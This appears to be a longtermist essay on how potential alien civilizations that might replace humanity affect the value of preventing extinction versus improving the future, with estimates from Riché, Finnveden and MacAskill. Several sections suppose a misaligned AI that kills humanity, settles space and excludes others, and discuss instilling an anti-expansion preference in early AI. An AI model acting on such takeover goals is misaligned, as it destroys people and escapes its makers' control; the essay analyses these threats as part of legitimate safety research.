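Suppose humanity's surviving future is worth 100 units. If the universe is otherwise empty, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 unit. If others would recover 84 percent of the resources, the same reduction is worth 0.16 units. Making the surviving future better by 1 unit is worth 1 unit in both cases, or slightly less given the chance that humanity doesn't survive.

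| Where q comes from | q | Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point | Improving the surviving future by 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty universe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Finnveden | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Riché | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1 |
| MacAskill's example, fully correlated | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| MacAskill's example, independent | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |

If Riché's figure is right, a project would have to cut extinction risk by more than six percentage points to do as much good as one that makes the future 1 percent better if humanity survives. If there were no alien civilizations, a cut of one percentage point would be enough.

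How much this changes someone's priorities depends on their earlier views. MacAskill already thought trajectory changes had over a hundred times the potential upside of survival, so a further factor of six doesn't change his ranking. Someone with Ord's hopes for the future would start with the two roughly equal. If they also accepted Riché's estimate, they would rank trajectory changes well ahead. Ord himself need not accept the estimate, since he thinks we are probably alone.

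MacAskill told Tremlett's symposium in 2025 that Riché's argument had for some time been one of his reasons for favoring trajectory change over preventing total extinction. But he thought it reduced the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Riché agreed, and said the reduction would be larger only if we learned that another civilization would soon arise on Earth, or that intelligent life is much more common than current estimates suggest, for instance because it can evolve around red dwarf stars. MacAskill's main reason for favoring trajectory change is still that we would probably fall far short of the best possible future, as he argued again in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025).

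Extinction can come second in such a ranking and still be a pressing risk, as MacAskill's 90 percent remark implies. With 10^30 expected future lives and a recovered share of 0.84, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point still adds 1.6 × 10^27 lives in expectation, even if another project would do six times as much good.

Aliens would not replace the people alive today, so protecting those people is a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on q. MacAskill told the symposium that the US government's usual figure of about $10 million per life implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Other participants doubted that a figure meant for small risks can be extended that far. Even a much lower figure would justify spending a great deal to prevent extinction.

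### AI that keeps others out

Tabarrok concluded that if aliens would replace us, people should be more willing to take large gambles on technologies such as AI and biotechnology, which could bring either disaster or enormous benefits. Greg Colbourn objected in the comments that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't stop at Earth, so it would endanger the aliens too. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for Tabarrok's advice about AI, because others can replace us only if the catastrophe leaves the space open to them.

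If a pandemic killed everyone, the space humanity would have settled would stay open to other civilizations. On Finnveden's rounded figures, they would eventually take 70 of humanity's 100 units, and the remaining 30 would be lost. If a misaligned AI instead killed everyone, settled all that space, did nothing of value with it and kept others out, all 100 units would be lost. Preventing the takeover would be worth about three times as much as preventing the pandemic (100/30). On Riché's figure, where others would take 84 percent, the ratio is about six.

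The threefold figure depends on several assumptions, and some of them are quite doubtful:

- The AI's civilization is worth nothing. The ratio falls if it has some value and rises if it contains a lot of suffering.
- Aliens would create as much value per unit of resources as we would.
- The AI spreads as far as humanity would have. An AI might be able to destroy humanity before it could keep itself running, and then the space would stay open. If the AI had only an even chance of spreading, the expected loss would be 65 units and the ratio would fall to about 2.2.
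- Whoever reaches a region first can hold it, and there are no gains from trade or losses from war. If aliens could drive the AI out, less would be lost. If the AI could conquer space that aliens already held, much more would be.
- No other species replaces us on Earth after the pandemic. If one did, the pandemic would cost less and the ratio would be higher.
- Resources keep until the aliens arrive. Stars burn out in the meantime, and Riché guesses that this would lower the recovered share from 84 to about 79 percent.

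The comparison also suggests a different kind of safety work. Riché proposes giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space, which their makers could remove later if the systems remained open to correction. If alignment failed, the AI might still destroy humanity, but it would leave space for other civilizations to settle. But the makers would have to instill this preference successfully in a system even though they had failed to give it the other goals they intended.

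## Would another civilization be as good as ours?

Most of the estimates so far assume that other civilizations would use resources as well as ours would. The table below instead varies s, the value they would create per unit of resources relative to ours, while keeping Riché's estimate that they would recover 84 percent of the resources humanity would have used.

| What others would do with the resources | s | Value of human survival, compared with an empty universe |
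|---|---|---|
| 30 percent more good than we would | 1.3 | −9% |
| As much good as we would | 1 | 16% |
| Half as much good | 0.5 | 58% |
| Nothing of value | 0 | 100% |
| Harm, half as large as the good we would do | −0.5 | 142% |

If s is negative, human survival is worth more than it would be in an empty universe, because it also prevents the harm others would do. If s is above 1/0.84, or about 1.19, human survival makes the long-term future worse, because others would do so much better with their 84 percent.

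MacAskill's 2025 essays on improving the future briefly address replacement. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, the research organization where he works, he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would rebuild civilization if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our region at around 50 percent. Preventing extinction is then good in expectation only if the replacements would not be much better than we are. If they would be equally good, he says, preventing extinction might be worth 75 percent less than it first appears. That figure follows from the two 50 percent chances, which leave a quarter of cases with no replacement. On those numbers, the replacements would have to be a third better than us before our survival did harm.

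*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), the introduction to the same series, leaves the possibility of another civilization replacing ours out of its main comparison. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and its future would then be 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would gain 2 percent of the best feasible value, while perfecting the surviving future would gain 72 percent, or 36 times as much. Discounting the gain from survival by 75 percent to account for replacement would raise the ratio to 144. The true ratio would be lower, because MacAskill counts AI takeover as a failure to survive, and an AI that took over could prevent another civilization from replacing ours.

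### Why others might be much like us

In *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, that we should assume we are typical unless we have evidence otherwise. To reject that assumption here, we would have to know both how humans differ from other intelligent species and how those differences would affect the use of whole galaxies over billions of years. Riché thinks we know so little about those effects that even a real difference between species should barely change our estimate. Riché's best guess is that other civilizations would create 95 to 99 percent as much value per unit of resources as we would.

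Riché also argues that the civilizations that occupy the most space would be more alike than a random sample of intelligent species. Life based on carbon and water probably starts earliest and most often, and only some planets suit it. One species then dominates its planet, one region gets ahead in technology, and a small group decides the values of the first superintelligent AI. On Earth that group might be ten people or ten thousand. Evolution may also give different species similar feelings, since pain keeps animals away from injury and pleasure draws them to food. Helping relatives and returning favors might also be an advantage in any social species.

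These pressures favor species that are capable, competitive and able to cooperate with each other. We can infer much less from them about how such species would treat outsiders who can't return a favor, and a civilization spread across galaxies might have power over a great many such outsiders. Riché is also far less certain than the best guess suggests, giving an 80 percent chance that s lies between 0.25 and 2. At the bottom of that range, survival has 79 percent of the value it would have in an empty universe, and at the top it does harm equal to 68 percent of that value.

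Research might narrow the range. Buhler (2023), in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, argues that predicting alien values is no harder than modeling how aliens spread, which Hanson and Cook have already tried to do. Biologists have written about how aliens might evolve, but Buhler knew of nobody working on what aliens would value. One commenter objected that a future superintelligence would be much better at answering this question than we are. That is probably true, but people have to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction before a superintelligence exists.

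### Why we might prefer a human future

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz judge the future by the preferences we would have after ideal reflection. They think those preferences probably depend on human culture or human brain structure. Our descendants would therefore be more likely than aliens to want what we would want on reflection, and they would have powerful tools for getting it.

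Aliens who don't share our values are unlikely to hold the opposite ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make this point about future agents in general. There are so many possible preferences that another agent's goals are much more likely to be unrelated to ours than opposed to them. That would put s near zero rather than far below it. But indifference can still do great harm. They also point out that people built factory farms to get meat, not to make animals suffer. A civilization that used conscious beings as tools without caring about them could push s below zero.

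Their argument matters most to people who expect humanity's future to be bad. Suppose our future would be worth −100, and aliens would do 50 percent more harm with the same resources. If we died out, they would recover 84 percent of the resources and produce a value of −126. Human survival would then be 26 units better than extinction, though still bad in itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that pessimists should become considerably less negative about preventing extinction, while optimists should value it moderately less than they would if space stayed empty.

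Finnveden gives a related reason that depends on moral anti-realism, the view that no moral facts hold independently of what anyone thinks. If you accept this view, you have some reason to expect more from humans, because you are human and so more likely to share their values. He is unsure how strong this effect is, since goals might converge to some extent. An alien could use the same argument to prefer its own species, so people who want to be impartial between species can't rely on it, though it still works for those who simply want their own values to prevail.

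Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks humans are unusually compassionate for an animal. Bonobos might have built a kinder civilization than ours, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a much crueler one. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to settle space would have to be fairly peaceful, since it would need to cooperate. Tomasik replied that it might keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty within the group that did not extend to outsiders. He also thought humans could be worse in one way, since minds modeled on ours might contain more of what we recognize as suffering.

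Anthony DiGiovanni, in a 2021 critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, doubts that any argument on this question will be robust, because we have only one example of a species that might settle space. Humans have extended moral concern from the tribe to other people, and partly to animals. They have also vastly expanded factory farming, committed genocides in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and shown more planned aggression than any other primate. If impartial concern grows out of cooperation, DiGiovanni thinks natural selection might lead aliens to care about suffering roughly as much as we do. If it depends on unusual features of some human cultures, we have less reason to expect it elsewhere.

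None of this supports a precise value of s. The argument from shared values seems to justify a value somewhat below 1 for anti-realists who care about their own values. The evidence about compassion is much weaker, because it comes from comparing humans with animals that have never had the power to build factory farms.

### Can we be typical and still improve our future?

Riché put the mediocrity argument to MacAskill and others at Tremlett's symposium in March 2025. MacAskill had some sympathy for it but saw a conflict between assuming we are typical and believing we can change how good our future is.

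Suppose our civilization's future is worth V, and that we could raise it to V+ or lower it to V− if we all worked on it. Which of these values should we assign to the future of an alien civilization? MacAskill thought choosing V would be arbitrary, and preferred to ask how our prospects compare with those of a civilization drawn at random. If we can change the value of our future, we should be able to conclude that we are doing quite a bit better or worse than the random draw.

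Riché replied that the choice hardly matters if V, V+ and V− differ by less than about 1 percent, and that larger differences would probably appear only once we knew much more about the effects of our actions. The people choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI, for instance, might know enough. This reply defends the mediocrity argument but somewhat weakens the case for trajectory change. If everyone working together could improve the future by only 1 percent, that work would be worth about as much as cutting extinction risk by six percentage points, even with Riché's 84 percent discount.

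Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, rejected the similarity hypothesis for a different reason. He said he could steer human futures towards those he judged best but could not control what aliens did, and he thought the best futures were far better than middling ones. Riché replied that the hypothesis is about the average value of human and alien civilizations, not how much anyone can influence them. John said he had understood that, and that his point was about the wide range of possible human futures and his ability to affect which one we get.

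John's point affects the average if we expect the steering to work. Suppose both civilizations would be worth 100 by default, and our efforts raise ours to 120. If others would still produce 84 after we died out, this 20 percent improvement would raise the value of our survival from 16 to 36. But aliens presumably have reformers too. If the 100 for a typical alien civilization already includes what its reformers achieve, ours give us an advantage only if they achieve more than usual.

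John then asked whether building and releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting another civilization take over. Riché said no, because such an AI is not drawn from the same distribution. Humanity and the aliens might still succeed in giving AI good values, while a misaligned AI comes from a civilization that has already failed. Suppose half of all civilizations succeed and create a future worth 1, while the rest create one worth 0. An unknown alien civilization is then worth 0.5 on average, and an AI that we know to be misaligned is worth 0. The 0.5 includes civilizations that lost control of their AI, so aliens who reached our stars might themselves be misaligned AI systems.

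### What doubt about moral convergence implies

MacAskill told the symposium that he was fairly skeptical that people would converge on the same moral views after AI reaches human level. He used "convergence" to mean that people hold the correct view on everything that matters significantly and are motivated to act on it. If all advanced civilizations converged in this sense, s would be close to 1, however different their ancestors were.

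Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that a surviving civilization would end up with good values. A dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. People with vast wealth might use it to live as long as possible or to build endless temples to their favorite god. The same things could happen in an alien civilization.

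Without convergence, two civilizations could differ enormously in value, but s could still be 1 on average. Suppose a civilization that finds and follows the right values is worth 100, and any other is worth 1. If humans and aliens each have a 5 percent chance of succeeding, their expected values are the same. If our chance is 10 percent and theirs is 5, our expected value is 10.9 and theirs is 5.95, so s falls to about 0.55. With a recovered share of 84 percent, our survival is then worth 54 percent of what it would be worth in an empty universe, compared with 16 percent when s is 1. MacAskill's doubts therefore don't imply that s is low, but even a small difference in the chance of success could change it a great deal.

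*Beyond Existential Risk* considers views on which total value has an upper limit, so that each additional happy life adds less than the one before. On these views, the value of our civilization depends on what aliens are doing elsewhere, which the paper considers absurd. But if the universe already contains an enormous number of beings, anything we do changes the total only slightly, and over such a small range each additional happy life adds nearly the same value. People who hold these views would therefore compare our civilization with a replacement in much the same way as people who think value has no limit, though they would care more about losses than gains.

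### Riché's combined figure

Riché multiplies the two estimates to get a single discount. If others recover 84 percent of the resources and create 90 percent as much value with them as humanity would, they replace about 75 percent of what humanity would have achieved (0.84 × 0.9 = 0.756). Preventing extinction then has about a quarter of the value it would have in an otherwise empty universe. The 90 percent figure is deliberately a little more cautious than Riché's best guess.

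The multiplication is sound if we read both numbers as ratios. Riché instead describes them as how "correct" two hypotheses are, while admitting that this is an abuse of language. With that description, readers can mistakenly treat a share of resources as a probability. Someone who is 90 percent sure that aliens would be as good as us still has to estimate how good they would be in the other 10 percent of cases. If they would do as much harm in those cases as we would do good, s is 0.8 rather than 0.9, and survival keeps a third of its value. Multiplying two averages also works only if they are unrelated, and they would be related if, for example, civilizations in crowded universes fought more wars.

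Riché draws three conclusions from the 75 percent figure. Work to reduce the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics would lose three quarters of its long-term value. Keeping misaligned AI from settling space would become worthwhile, whereas in Riché's model it has no value if nobody else would use the space. AI safety work should focus less on whether Earth produces a spacefaring civilization and more on whether that civilization would have good values.

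In the optimistic case of Riché's simple model, AI has an even chance of being aligned. Aligned AI always leads to space settlement, while misaligned AI does so half the time and creates nothing of value. The table uses Riché's formulas to compare the options by benefit per unit of effort, not yet adjusted for how hard each probability is to change.

| Aim | If nobody would replace us | If others would replace 75% of the value |
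|---|---|---|
| Make it likelier that Earth settles space, for example by preventing pandemics | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Keep misaligned AI from settling space | 0 | 0.50 |
| Make it likelier that whoever settles space from Earth is aligned | 1 | 1 |
| Split effort between settlement and alignment | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Keeping misaligned AI out of space is nearly as valuable here as work that combines survival with alignment. Its value falls sharply, to about 0.015, in Riché's pessimistic case, where AI has only a 1 percent chance of being aligned. It falls that far because the model assumes that aliens would be nearly as bad at alignment as we are.

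Riché considers whether some AI safety work could do harm. A weak misaligned AI might destroy humanity and then fail to survive or spread, leaving space to other civilizations. Preventing that without improving alignment could give a stronger misaligned AI time to take over and fill the space. Riché thinks this possibility is unlikely to make such work harmful overall.

The effect of Riché's advice to focus on who settles space depends partly on how often misaligned AI would spread there. MacAskill, commenting on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), wrote that AI would settle the stars in essentially every case where it disempowered humanity. He put the chance of an event by 2100 that permanently prevents Earth-originating life from settling the stars below 1 percent. If he is right, almost every future leads to settlement, so Riché's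 advice would change little about AI safety work. Riché accepts that this would follow.

The model's assumption that a misaligned AI's civilization is worth nothing is also open to question. MacAskill told the symposium that he was at least 80 percent confident that many AI systems would be conscious if AI took over. Their lives might be good or bad, so the civilization's value would be unlikely to be exactly zero.

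### If creating happy people adds no value

All these calculations count additional happy lives as a benefit, but Michael St Jules, an independent researcher at the symposium, disagrees. On his view, bringing happy people into existence doesn't make things better, but if people are going to exist, we should want their lives to go well. Preventing extinction then benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die, but the happiness of later generations is no reason to ensure that they exist. Since our descendants could far outnumber those billions if we survive, St Jules thought it better to prioritize how well their lives go.

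Mogensen argued against this view using four outcomes. The numbers show how well each person's life goes, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Person | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Third | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C seem equally good, because they contain the same number of people at the same levels of welfare. C and D contain the same three people and the same total welfare, so a utilitarian should rank them equally too. (Mogensen said D's total was higher, but the argument works either way.) So if B were better than A, D would be too. But D only adds a happy person to A, which on St Jules's view is no improvement. The view therefore implies that B is not better than A, even though B replaces a life not worth living with two good ones. St Jules found the example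 compelling, but took it as a reason to doubt that there is a single ranking of outcomes from better to worse.

Aliens complicate St Jules's position. Our descendants might help aliens, harm them, come into conflict with them, or take resources they would otherwise have used. Human survival could therefore be good or bad for aliens, even if creating more humans has no value in itself.

MacAskill pointed out that on a strict version of the view, aliens are easier to benefit than our descendants. Almost anything we do changes which people are born later, so we can rarely make a particular future human better off. St Jules largely agreed, but noted that wider versions of the view still prefer a happier person to a less happy one, even if they are different people. MacAskill said that our actions today don't change which distant aliens will exist, so we could benefit specific aliens by leaving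 them resources. The strict view would count only the benefit to aliens who would have existed anyway and could now use more resources, not the happiness of the many who would exist only because we left the space free.
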